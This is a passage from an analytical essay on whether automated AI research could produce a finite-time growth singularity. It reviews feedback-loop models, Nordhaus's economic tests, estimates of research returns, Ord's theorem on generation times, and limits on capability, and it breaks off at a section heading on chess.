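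Tasks that people must do therefore rule out a singularity if their share stays fixed or shrinks at a steady pace. But progress in AI may itself determine how quickly the share shrinks. If each doubling of A lets machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human work, the ceiling on research speed rises as a power of A and feeds back into A's growth. With β = 0.5, the growth exponent exceeds 1 if each doubling automates more than about 16 per cent of what remains and the machines do their own tasks fast enough. People still do some of the work at every date before the singularity, but their share shrinks too fast to be a lasting constraint.

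*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* applies this kind of model to AI research, with compute in place of capital. Including capability as well as efficiency can strengthen or weaken the case for a singularity. Growing capability can produce acceleration that an efficiency-only model leaves out, but if AI remains unable to do some essential task, even unlimited efficiency gains can leave the speed of research almost unchanged.

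### Networks of feedback loops

AI research depends on better chips, which depend on research in other fields, and on revenue to pay for them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy with several research sectors, in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. In their model, automation can strengthen a technological feedback loop, in which sectors improve one another's tools, and an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas.

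The feedback loops in software and chips have to be considered together, because they can produce a singularity jointly even if neither could alone. Suppose that AI does all the research in both sectors, and that the amount of AI labour is the efficiency of the software multiplied by the computing power of the chips. If AI labour grows at the rate G, each sector can sustain growth at G times its own research returns ratio. If the ratio is 0.8 for software and 0.3 for chips, neither sector could produce a singularity by itself, because both ratios are below 1. But software grows at 0.8G and chips at 0.3G, so AI labour, their product, grows at 1.1G. This is faster than G, so growth accelerates. In this simplified case, the condition for a singularity is that the ratios add up to more than 1.

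The economic loop adds another term to the sum. If a 1 per cent increase in AI labour raises output enough for companies to buy 0.1 per cent more chips, that term is 0.1. Two sectors with ratios of 0.7 and 0.25 add up to 0.95, just short of the threshold, but the extra investment raises the total to 1.05, which is above it.

Partial automation can matter for the same reason. If machines do 5 per cent of the research in a sector, and other inputs can make up for a shortage of human work, the sector contributes about a twentieth of its full ratio. This small addition may be decisive if software alone is already close to 1. In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues matched to recent trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere led to a singularity within six years. The simulation assumes full automation of software research, which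 is the hardest condition to meet, and the six-year figure depends on it.

Davidson and colleagues also find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough. This agrees with the calculation for a shrinking human share, and it means that much of the disagreement is about how quickly automation removes bottlenecks rather than whether they exist. Researchers can use a model to calculate the required speed, but not to establish that the last tasks will be as easy to automate as the first.

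World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* states that growth explodes when each dollar the economy spends on running AI models eventually returns more than a dollar of output. Taken literally, this condition is too weak, since a savings account also returns more than a dollar but grows only exponentially. The condition has to be proportional, with a 1 per cent increase in AI labour eventually leading to a further increase of more than 1 per cent. An economy could make a large profit on every AI system it ran and still be well below that threshold.

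Organisations, like sectors, can form a network. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology, where it is the average number of people each patient infects. The paper's version compares the strength of the feedback from AI to AI research with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the number is below 1, the effect of an improvement fades from one cycle to the next. The paper also finds that when organisations share their improvements, the whole research community can amplify its own progress even though no single member does. For example, if each improvement at either of two similar laboratories leads to 0.6 of a comparable improvement there and 0.5 at the other, it produces 1.1 new improvements in total. A laboratory that measured only its own feedback would find 0.6 and wrongly conclude that the process was fading.

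## Whether the measured feedback is strong enough

Every model of machine research has a threshold, and only measurement can show which side of it the real world is on. Economists have looked for evidence in national accounts, where an acceleration would eventually appear, and in the records of AI research, where it would probably begin.

### Nordhaus's tests of the economy

The Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for an acceleration in American economic data in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017). He models an economy with two inputs, labour and "information capital", meaning computers and software whose productivity improves at a steady rate. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace one input with the other. If it is below 1, labour eventually limits growth however cheap computing becomes. If it is above 1, information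 capital accounts for a growing share of production, including the production of more information capital, and growth accelerates. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and information productivity rising by 10 per cent a year, growth goes "off the charts" after about 70 years. The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* points out that this happens even though the rate of innovation never changes.

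In Nordhaus's equations, the growth rate rises exponentially once capital accounts for nearly all production. This is a Type I growth explosion, not a finite-time singularity. He dates the singularity to when growth passes 20 per cent a year. His tests therefore check for acceleration, and passing all of them would not show that output would become infinite in finite time.

| What Nordhaus examined | What an approaching singularity would produce | What he found in the United States | Result |
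| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Substitution between capital and labour | An elasticity above 1 | Close to 1, and not reliably different from it | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | A rising rate | A peak in the 1950s, and about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | A rise | A rise of almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital relative to output | An accelerating rise | A slow fall since 1960 | Negative |
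| Information capital's share of all capital | A rise | A rise, although the share of computer equipment had recently fallen | Positive |
| Productivity outside information technology | A rise, if official figures miss improvements in computing | No broad rise | Negative |

The last test addresses the complaint that statisticians fail to count what Silicon Valley produces. If they undercounted the computing that other industries buy, those industries would appear to produce more from the same inputs, so their measured productivity would jump.

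Two of the six tests were positive, but both suggest that the singularity is far off. In the simulation, growth passes 20 per cent when capital receives about 80 per cent of income. At the recent pace, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would take more than a century to dominate the capital stock. Nordhaus calls such projections primitive. They extend recent trends linearly, whereas the hypothesis under test is that those trends will accelerate.

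He also asked whether consumers might speed up growth by shifting their spending toward the goods whose production improves fastest. Across 89 categories of American spending since 1929, the share spent on goods whose prices fell fastest declined slightly. This slowed the growth of consumption, but only by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Even a strong shift toward those goods would not have produced a singularity in his model, because growth could not exceed the rate of improvement in the fastest sector.

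The journal version, Nordhaus (2021), predates the recent advances in AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of his tests up to date: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of the capital stock. It omits the elasticity of substitution and unmeasured productivity because timely figures aren't available. It also omits the ratio of capital to output because, in theory, the ratio might fall if machines drove growth, as each unit of capital would probably produce more and more. Nordhaus's own equations support this. In the limit, output is proportional to A·K, so output per unit of capital rises with A, unless statisticians count better machines as more capital.

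The tracker has 12 indicators, including additions such as interest rates and electricity generation. In July 2026 it classed two as strong evidence of an economic transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and the lab saw "no decisive evidence" overall. The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. The lab compares each indicator with simulations centred on its 2010 level, so a trend that began long before modern AI can count as strong evidence just by continuing. The lab describes both strong indicators as continuing their historical trends. The growth rates of output, total factor productivity and labour productivity are all neutral. Nordhaus's data similarly showed the make-up of capital changing without growth accelerating.

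### Estimating the research returns ratio

AI research could speed itself up for some time before national accounts registered it. Whether it can do so depends largely on the research returns ratio r. In Jones's equation, steady growth in research effort sustains r times as much growth in technology, so dividing one growth rate by the other gives an estimate:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research effort

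Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. If that requirement falls to a third each year, efficiency triples. The formula uses logarithmic growth rates, so tripling every year is a rate of ln(3), or about 1.10. If research effort also triples each year, r is 1.

The formula is exact only while efficiency grows at a constant rate. It underestimates r if progress is still speeding up in response to earlier increases in effort, and overestimates it if progress is slowing.

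The alternative is a regression. Dividing Jones's equation by A and taking logarithms gives

log(growth rate of A) = log(δ) + λ·log(L) − β·log(A)

An economist with a long enough record of researchers and technology can estimate λ and β. But if researchers and technology have both grown steadily, many pairs of values fit equally well. A record that fits λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 fits λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25 just as well, because the two terms still cancel. Both pairs give an r of 1.2 but different growth exponents, so a record of steady growth can show which side of the threshold a process is on, but not how sharply it would accelerate.

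*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) and Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) likewise estimated that in software and AI algorithms, better technology alone does not make discoveries come fast enough for growth to accelerate. These findings correspond to a positive β in Jones's notation. When AI supplies the labour, the outcome depends on r instead.

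Even then, r describes the whole feedback only if AI does all the research. Ord notes that a 2025 model by Davidson and Tom Houlden combines human and AI labour, with the AI share rising as the systems become more efficient.

The output side of the ratio is uncertain. Estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency collected by Cunningham and colleagues range from 1.5-fold to tenfold. The lower ones cover only pretraining, when a model learns from a large body of general data, while the highest covers the entire process of building a model. If research effort triples each year, these estimates imply an r between about 0.4 and 2.1.

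Research effort combines several inputs, and the usual method weights the growth of each by its share of spending. The number of staff at leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. By one estimate, salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If staff grew 2.5-fold and chips 3.3-fold, with weights of one-third and two-thirds, research effort would have tripled each year. With efficiency also tripling, r is 1. Counting only staff would give an r of 1.2, which is above the threshold.

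### The computing power that experiments need

Counting experiments as an input lowers r. It also limits what AI labour can achieve, because adding researchers, human or artificial, does not add the chips that experiments need. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 a tenth of OpenAI's research computing went into the final training of the models it released, and the rest went into experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a released model.

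Suppose that a laboratory spends a third of its budget on labour, and that the last dollar spent on each input adds the same amount of research. A 1 per cent increase in labour then raises research effort by a third of a per cent. If r is 1 for research effort as a whole, a 1 per cent increase in AI labour can sustain only a third of a per cent of further progress while the supply of experiments stays fixed. On these figures, automating all the labour would fall well short of the threshold, although better software could make up some of the shortfall by making experiments cheaper.

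This calculation describes small changes around today's mix of inputs. As AI labour becomes plentiful, labour's contribution stays high if AI researchers can get the same results from fewer experiments, by choosing them better or reasoning more carefully beforehand, but shrinks towards zero if every idea needs a large test run. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, used changes in the relative price of labour and computing to try to measure which case is closer to the truth, but their findings were inconclusive.

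Laboratories could learn more by giving teams random amounts of labour and computing power, though this would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If most expected little from either alone and a great deal from both together, experiments would be a severe bottleneck.

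### The calculation behind the 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could accelerate with no growth in human labour, computing power or any other outside input. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

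They set r at 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. To measure capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. Judging by past models, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. This figure comes from studies of training compute, so applying it to algorithms assumes that better algorithms and more computing power are interchangeable.

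A gain of 0.065 points in capability must therefore raise research effort enough to produce another 1 per cent of efficiency. If r is 1, each full point must raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from the productivity gains AI engineers report that the actual increase has been around 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms would lead to about 0.6 per cent of further improvement, and successive rounds would get smaller.

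The conclusion depends heavily on r. The table varies only the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, using the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | r | Increase in research effort needed per index point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.83 | 18% |
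| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | The entire process | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | The entire process | 2.10 | 7% |

The threshold falls below 9 per cent with the last estimate, and by the same calculation self-sustaining acceleration has already begun. With the first estimate, the feedback would have to be more than four times as strong as it appears to be for acceleration to sustain itself.

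The 9 per cent figure is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to calculate it, by multiplying the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems by a measure of how well a better model can replace more copies of a worse one. Estimates of that measure range from 0.15 to 0.3. A return of 9 per cent would therefore require laboratories to spend 30 to 60 per cent of their research budgets on running AI, and 15 per cent would require at least half. Laboratories don't publish these figures, but Cunningham and colleagues think they still spend little on running AI compared with salaries and experiments. If so, either engineers overstate how much AI helps them, or laboratories have not yet adjusted their spending to what the systems can do, or the measure is out of date.

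In a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that assesses what AI systems can do, two of the researchers describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They are least certain about how capability affects the rate of algorithmic progress, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation also leaves out the economic loop, in which better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. Including it would raise the total, although Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly.

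They do find that the return has been increasing, but it would have to rise by about two-thirds to reach 15 per cent. Such an acceleration could begin without showing up in Nordhaus's tests, because the loop needs only the abilities that help with AI research, and these may improve faster than the abilities other industries would pay for. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years.

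### The laboratories' own figures

Much of the evidence that the feedback is strengthening comes from the companies that build the systems. Their figures are self-reported, and outsiders can't easily check them. Cunningham and colleagues collect several:

- Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Mythos Preview gives a productivity gain of roughly fourfold, based on a survey. METR's own survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, also self-reported.
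- Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reported in 2026 that the number of lines of code each engineer merged per day had risen about eightfold since 2024.
- OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

The threshold concerns the extra gain in productivity from each further improvement in the models, which none of these numbers measures. A fourfold gain describes how much faster people work with AI than without it. If that gain stayed at four, research would be faster but would not keep accelerating. At 9 per cent per point, research effort quadruples over about 16 points of the capabilities index, and at 15 per cent it quadruples over about 10. A fourfold gain could therefore be above or below the threshold, depending on how much the models improved while productivity rose.

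An engineer's output is also only part of research effort. If labour accounts for a third of that effort and the supply of experiments is fixed, making every researcher four times as productive raises total research effort by about 60 per cent. Lines of code are an even weaker measure, because AI can make code longer as well as better, and an engineer may write more code without having more good ideas to test.

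OpenAI's 100-fold increase shows how quickly its researchers have adopted AI, but the share can't have started above 1 per cent. If computing for AI researchers is growing this fast, total research effort may be growing much faster than threefold a year, in which case r is lower than 1 unless algorithmic progress has sped up to match. Cunningham and colleagues keep the growth in effort at threefold a year because they do not know how much of the budget this computing takes up.

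The systems have had mixed results in tests of what they can do without help. According to company documentation for Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they solved few complex debugging problems. The feedback could therefore be strong for the parts of research that AI does well and weak for the rest.

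### Returns over a finite range

Cunningham and colleagues show how uneven ability could produce temporary acceleration. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and that AI can improve only one of them. Progress on that process may accelerate for a while. But even if it eventually needs no computing at all, the other process will need as much as before, so overall efficiency can at most double. A process can also be close to its own limit. If code already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, rewriting it can at most double its speed. In both cases the measured feedback could be above 1 today and fall below it later.

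All these estimates face Ord's more general objection that returns over a limited range can neither confirm a singularity nor rule one out. Rising growth rates don't prove that a singularity is coming either. If a measure of intelligence grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, and the pattern continued, it would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This eventually outgrows every exponential but is finite at every date.

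Local estimates are still some evidence, and Ord recommends also tracking how they change and how short one pass round the feedback loop can become. By that standard, the upward trend that Cunningham and colleagues report is better evidence about the future than the gap between 9 and 15 per cent, since either figure could easily be wrong by more than that gap. Ord warns that small differences in returns near the threshold lead to very different long-run behaviour, and that measurements of intelligence are rough. A company or regulator that waited for a reliable reading above 1 might not get one in time.

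Local estimates are more useful for predicting the next few years, which does not require knowing what happens at infinity. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency is now tripling each year. Once it has improved tenfold, in about two years, it will be growing fourfold a year if the growth exponent p is 1.1, and about 2.4-fold if p is 0.9. Researchers could tell these outcomes apart if they could measure the yearly gain accurately, but published estimates of that gain currently range from 1.5-fold to tenfold, partly because they cover different stages of training.

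## Discrete research steps and finite limits

The equations that reach infinity at a finite date assume that each improvement immediately starts helping to produce the next one. In AI research there is usually a delay. A better training method speeds up research only after a laboratory has trained a model with it, and a better chip design only after a factory has made the chips. Ord calls the time for one pass around this feedback loop the generation time, a term borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He argues that whether growth can be singular depends largely on the generation time.

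The loops differ in length. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, while designing a better way to pretrain models takes months. An AI system can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tasks and tools, in seconds. Ord compares these loops to the howl that builds up when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. A continuous equation describes such short steps well enough, but steps of months or years can change the result.

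### Growth in steps

Let A_n be the capability of the system after n passes round the loop. If each pass adds an amount that depends on the current capability, then

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

In the stepwise counterpart of dA/dt = f(A), each research step adds f(A) to A. If f(A) = A², A starts at 1 and each step lasts a year, the continuous solution reaches infinity at the end of the first year. The stepwise A is 2 at that point, and in the following years it reaches 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. After ten years it has 209 digits. It grows superexponentially but is finite at every date.

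Even with a steeper growth rule, such as f(A) = e^A, A stays finite at every date. It grows like a tower of exponentials that gains a level with every research step, but only finitely many steps fit before any date, and each adds a finite amount. The same holds if the steps get shorter, as long as they never fall below some minimum length.

### Ord's theorem

If nothing stops the passes from getting shorter, a singularity becomes possible again. Ord's theorem gives the exact requirement. When A grows in steps, it has a finite-time singularity if and only if both of these conditions hold:

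- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains add up to infinity.

For A to become infinite by a finite date, the generation times must have a finite sum and the gains an infinite one. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many passes finish before any given date, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite sum, A never rises above its starting level plus that sum, however many passes there are.

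If both conditions hold, A exceeds any given level before the total of all the generation times has elapsed. Because the gains add up to infinity, a finite number of passes takes A above that level, and those passes finish before then.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other, as two of Ord's examples show. In the first, the nth pass takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it has 620 digits after four passes, which take about two years. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so there is no singularity. In the second, the nth pass takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n to A. These times add up to about 100.6 years, at which point A becomes infinite, although the first million passes raise it by only 14.

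The two schedules would be almost impossible to distinguish using records. A million passes take 14.4 years on the first and 13.5 on the second. It is therefore impossible to tell from past generation times, as from past growth rates, whether a real process is heading for a singularity.

The theorem also explains why the doubling time can shrink towards zero without A becoming infinite in finite time. Suppose that A starts at 2 and squares every month, giving 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. The first month contains one doubling, the second two, the third four and the fourth eight. The average doubling time halves every month, whereas on a p = 2 hyperbola it halves with every doubling. Because the number of doublings per month also doubles, each batch still takes a full month, and A remains finite at every date.

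### A floor under the generation time

Ord illustrates a shrinking generation time with a simplified version of Solomonoff's model. In it, AIs that do research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 24 + 12 + 6 + … adds up to 48 months, so speed doubles infinitely many times before four years have passed.

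Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month. The first five take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or 46.5 in total. The sixth would have taken about three weeks, but it takes a month, as does every later one.

| Speed, compared with the start | Months elapsed, no floor | Months elapsed, one-month floor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 24 | 24 |
| 8 | 42 | 42 |
| 32 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| 64 | 47.25 | 47.5 |
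| 1,024 | 47.95 | 51.5 |
| 1,048,576 | 47.99995 | 61.5 |

After month 46.5, speed doubles every month, which is a 4,096-fold increase each year. This growth is very fast, but it is not a singularity. If the minimum generation time were six months, speed would eventually grow fourfold each year. In practice, the length of the minimum generation time therefore matters far more than whether one exists.

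If part of each doubling takes a fixed amount of time, the doubling time cannot fall below that amount. Suppose the first doubling takes 24 months, with 18 spent on design, which faster AI researchers can shorten, and six on manufacturing, which they cannot. If design time halves with each doubling, the first three doublings take 24, 15 and 10.5 months, and later ones approach six months.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero. Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that repeatedly shorten the training of their successors, but did not suggest that this could go on indefinitely. Loops that take seconds already exist, but Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly, because rewriting a system's scaffold leaves the underlying model unchanged. His view is a judgement about technology and does not follow from the theorem. To make it easier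 to check, he suggests that policymakers could require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on tasks with checkable answers.

Without such a floor, a singularity is still possible with discrete steps. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models improvements that arrive at random, each multiplying capability by some factor. The more capable the AI, the sooner the next improvement tends to arrive. A is certain to reach infinity if the research returns ratio r is above 1, and never does if r is 1 or less, as in the continuous equation. When r is above 1, the expected waits between improvements shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, so Ord's condition on generation times holds.

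Randomness makes the date of the singularity uncertain. Li and colleagues illustrate this with estimates from a working paper by Chan and colleagues, in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes about 0.76 times as long as the one before. If each improvement doubles capability, capability becomes infinite after 19 months on average, but the model's 90 per cent range is about 10 to 32 months.

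### Research that overlaps

One objection is that research does not proceed in separate passes. Laboratories work on several models at once, and engineers adopt small improvements every day, so capability may rise almost smoothly even if each improvement takes months to feed back into research.

Ord answers with an equation that has a time delay:

dA/dt = f(A(t − T))

Capability, A, now rises continuously, at a rate that depends on its level T months earlier. During the first T months, that rate depends only on levels from before the start, which are all finite, so A is still finite at the end of the period. The same reasoning applies to every later period of T months, so with a fixed delay A never reaches infinity at a finite date. A singularity is possible only if the delay shrinks to zero fast enough.

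Li and colleagues prove a similar result for Jones's research equation with AI labour. They assume that an improvement takes a time D to reach the AI workforce, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the current level of technology:

dA/dt = cA(t)^(1−β)·(kA(t − D))^λ

Here c and k are constants. The equation becomes simpler in terms of B = A^β. Because dB/dt is βA^(β−1) times dA/dt, the current level of A cancels out, leaving

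dB/dt = C·B(t − D)^r

where C combines the constants and r is again λ/β. Without the delay, this is a power law that reaches infinity whenever r is above 1. With any fixed delay, B and A stay finite at every date, however large r is.

Growth is still very fast when r is above 1. In the long run, each period of length D multiplies the logarithm of A by r. If D is three months and r is 1.386, a value Li and colleagues use only as an illustration, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. A would then grow from a thousand to a million in about 6.4 months and to a trillion in the next 6.4.

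In the continuous model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, growth that keeps accelerating in proportion to progress always leads to a finite-time singularity. With a fixed delay, the growth rate still rises without limit, but it rises ever more slowly relative to A, and there is no finite-time singularity.

Ord's argument therefore still holds when research overlaps, provided every route from an improvement back to research takes some minimum time. The proof by Li and colleagues does not cover systems in which part of the feedback acts instantly. Ichida's equations, in which growth depends on a memory that includes the most recent past, show that such feedback can produce a singularity. No real loop is instantaneous, but some are very short, so it matters in practice whether the short loops could sustain growth by themselves or would soon be held up by the longer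 ones.

### Ceilings on capability

Growth also has to end if A cannot rise above a certain level. Ord describes possible ceilings at very different levels. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict every chaotic system. The resources within reach impose a lower ceiling, since the Sun is only one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy. The best possible silicon chip or neural network may fall well short of what those resources allow, and some skills may be missing from the available training data. An explosion could also stall earlier because of a weakness in the system that started it. Ord objects to the unstated assumption that an explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself, which leads people to treat the resulting system as all-knowing or perfectly rational.

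The laws of physics allow many doublings of storage capacity. Sandberg cites the Bekenstein bound, which limits how much information an object of a given size and energy can hold. For an object of one kilogram and one metre, the limit is around 10^43 bits. A storage device of that size that held 10^13 bits, a little over a terabyte, could double its capacity about 100 times before reaching the limit. On the schedule of 24, 12, 6 months and so on, these doublings would finish before month 48. If each doubling took at least one month, they would take almost 12 years.

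Even exponential growth in material resources must eventually end, because nothing travels faster than light and the volume a civilisation can reach by expanding into space therefore grows at most with the cube of time. The growth rate of t³ is 3/t, which is 3 per cent a year after a century and 0.3 per cent after a millennium. Sandberg finds it less obvious that knowledge or culture has a limit, although a universe of finite complexity might contain only a finite number of useful facts.

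The standard equation for growth towards a ceiling K is the logistic:

dA/dt = gA(1 − A/K)

A then follows an S-shaped curve and gains the most per year when it reaches half of K. The ceiling K is hard to estimate from early data, because growth is only 1 per cent slower than exponential when A is a hundredth of K.

In a dispute that Sandberg describes, Theodore Modis fitted a logistic curve to the growing complexity of the events on his list of milestones. The curve placed the present about halfway through the history of the universe, with change about to slow down. Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of major shifts was doubling every decade. Critics then questioned Kurzweil's method and whether the data were independent. An S-curve fitted to incomplete growth is no more reliable than an exponential, since the data may not determine its upper half.

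A ceiling can also be temporary. In the 1970s, François Meyer and Jacques Vallée argued that growth in fields such as power and typesetting was probably hyperbolic overall, even though each technology followed an S-curve. Luís Bettencourt and his colleagues proposed something similar for cities, where wealth and innovation grow faster than population. In their model, a growing city would eventually run short of resources and collapse unless a large enough innovation started a new cycle of growth.

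Each cycle is shorter than the last, by an amount that depends on the city's size when it starts. If output rises as the 1.2th power of population and each cycle starts with twice as many people as the one before, it lasts 0.87 times as long. Infinitely many cycles would then take less than eight times as long as the first, and by Ord's theorem the population would become infinite. People would have to produce major innovations at intervals that shrink toward zero, so a minimum time per innovation would prevent the singularity here too.

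### The phases of an explosion

Ord combines the floor and the ceiling in a sequence that he considers plausible:

1. Human researchers drive progress, and capability grows exponentially at a familiar pace.
2. AI takes over more of the research and shortens the generation time. The growth rate rises, so growth is superexponential.
3. The generation time reaches its floor. If each pass still improves capability by the same percentage, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
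4. Capability approaches its ceiling and levels off.

If each pass in the third phase added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, capability would rise in a straight line.

In the example with a one-month floor, superexponential growth lasts 46.5 months, and capability then doubles every month. If the ceiling is about a trillion times the starting level, or 40 doublings, the monthly doubling can last at most another 35 months.

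The phases can also merge. Suppose that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, again starting from 24 months. The process then needs 31 doublings and about 19 years to reach the one-month floor. If the ceiling were a million times the starting level, or 20 doublings, growth would level off before reaching that floor.

During the second phase, a hyperbola could fit the data well and still wrongly predict everything after that phase. The fit would probably worsen before the phase ended, because the growth rate rises more slowly as the generation time nears its minimum. Ord does not think the absence of a singularity justifies complacency. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress, along with many of the same dangers.

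### What a model's infinity means

If floors and ceilings keep real quantities finite, it is unclear how to interpret an equation that makes them infinite. Some economists, such as Hakenes and Irmen, reject such an equation because of the infinity, and Sandberg observes that growth modelers often choose equations that rule it out.

The computer scientist Ed Felten takes a similar position on AI in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. He knows of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity, and says that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows superexponentially. Paul Christiano replied in the comments that the population growth rate had risen from 0.001 per cent a year to 0.01, 0.1 and then 1 per cent. Felten's generalisation therefore looks too strong. He is right, however, that superexponential growth need not lead to a singularity.

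Rejecting every model that eventually predicts something impossible would also rule out models of steady growth. An economy that grew by 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years would become about 10^86 times as large, a factor greater than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Economists still use exponential equations because nobody applies them over such long periods. A hyperbola differs because it fails at a definite date, which may be close. This is a good reason not to use the model near that date, but it isn't evidence that the model describes the present badly.

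Johansen and Sornette go further and argue that singularities do not occur in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". They compare this to a coin spinning on a table. In the ideal equations, the coin turns ever faster as it settles, completing infinitely many turns in a finite period. Friction halts a real coin's acceleration just before the end, and the coin stops abruptly. They see the fall in population growth since 1970 as friction of this kind. The fall began about 80 years before their critical date of 2052, a gap equal to 4 per cent of the 2,000 years they studied.

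They add that familiar kinds of innovation cannot prevent the transition, because they feed the acceleration. Their scenarios for what follows include a severe recession, a gradual move to an economy based on knowledge instead of material wealth, and the colonisation of other planets, which might lead to another singularity centuries later.

The range of these scenarios exposes a weakness in the argument. If an equation gives an impossible result for 2052, the actual trend must depart from it before then, but the equation does not determine what changes or how abruptly. A transition lasting four per cent of two millennia takes about a human lifetime, so it seems sudden only on the longer scale, and the world's population has more than doubled since 1970. A logistic curve changes from acceleration to slowdown without having a singularity, so a change in the pattern of growth is not evidence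 that one was approaching.

The predicted infinity is more informative when we know what mechanism prevents it. In the schedule of 24, 12, 6 months and so on, the time left until the singularity at the end of each doubling equals the length of that doubling. A minimum doubling time therefore takes effect between one and two times its own length before the predicted date. If no doubling can take less than a month, growth leaves the singular path less than two months before month 48.

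Sandberg and Ord both place the infinity outside the range in which the model works. Sandberg judges a model's plausibility by how well it fits past and present growth, rather than by whether it breaks down in the future. Ord considers a hyperbola successful if it fits a substantial part of the curve better than equally simple alternatives and explains why growth is accelerating. Li and colleagues report that Chan and colleagues likewise treat infinite progress as the point where their own model breaks down.

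This is the most defensible of the three views, but it makes a hyperbola hard to refute unless its users say in advance where they expect it to fail, which they can do by estimating the limits. For example, the p = 2 curve that starts at 2 per cent growth a year reaches infinity after 50 years. If the only limit is a gradual ceiling at a million times the starting level, the growth rate is still within 1 per cent of the hyperbola's when the quantity has risen 10,000-fold, less than two days before the hyperbola reaches infinity. If no doubling can take less than a month, the hyperbola fails after a 300-fold rise, and if the minimum is a year, it fails after a 25-fold rise.

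## How the result depends on what is measured

The models so far treat A as a number with a settled meaning. This is more or less justified when A is population or output, which can be counted in people or dollars. Intelligence has no such unit, so the claim that it grows hyperbolically has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale.

Ord points out that researchers do not agree on what to measure. Many test a system on a wide variety of tasks and count how many it completes. The AI researcher François Chollet argues instead that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, so if two systems have equal skills, the one that needed less data to learn them is more intelligent.

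Even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems, the ranking would not show how much better one system is than another. Suppose a laboratory releases a better system every year for five years. Scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 would match the ranking, but so would 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, or 12, 15, 20, 30 and 60. The last set lies on a hyperbola that reaches infinity a year after the fifth release.

### Linear and exponential progress in chess

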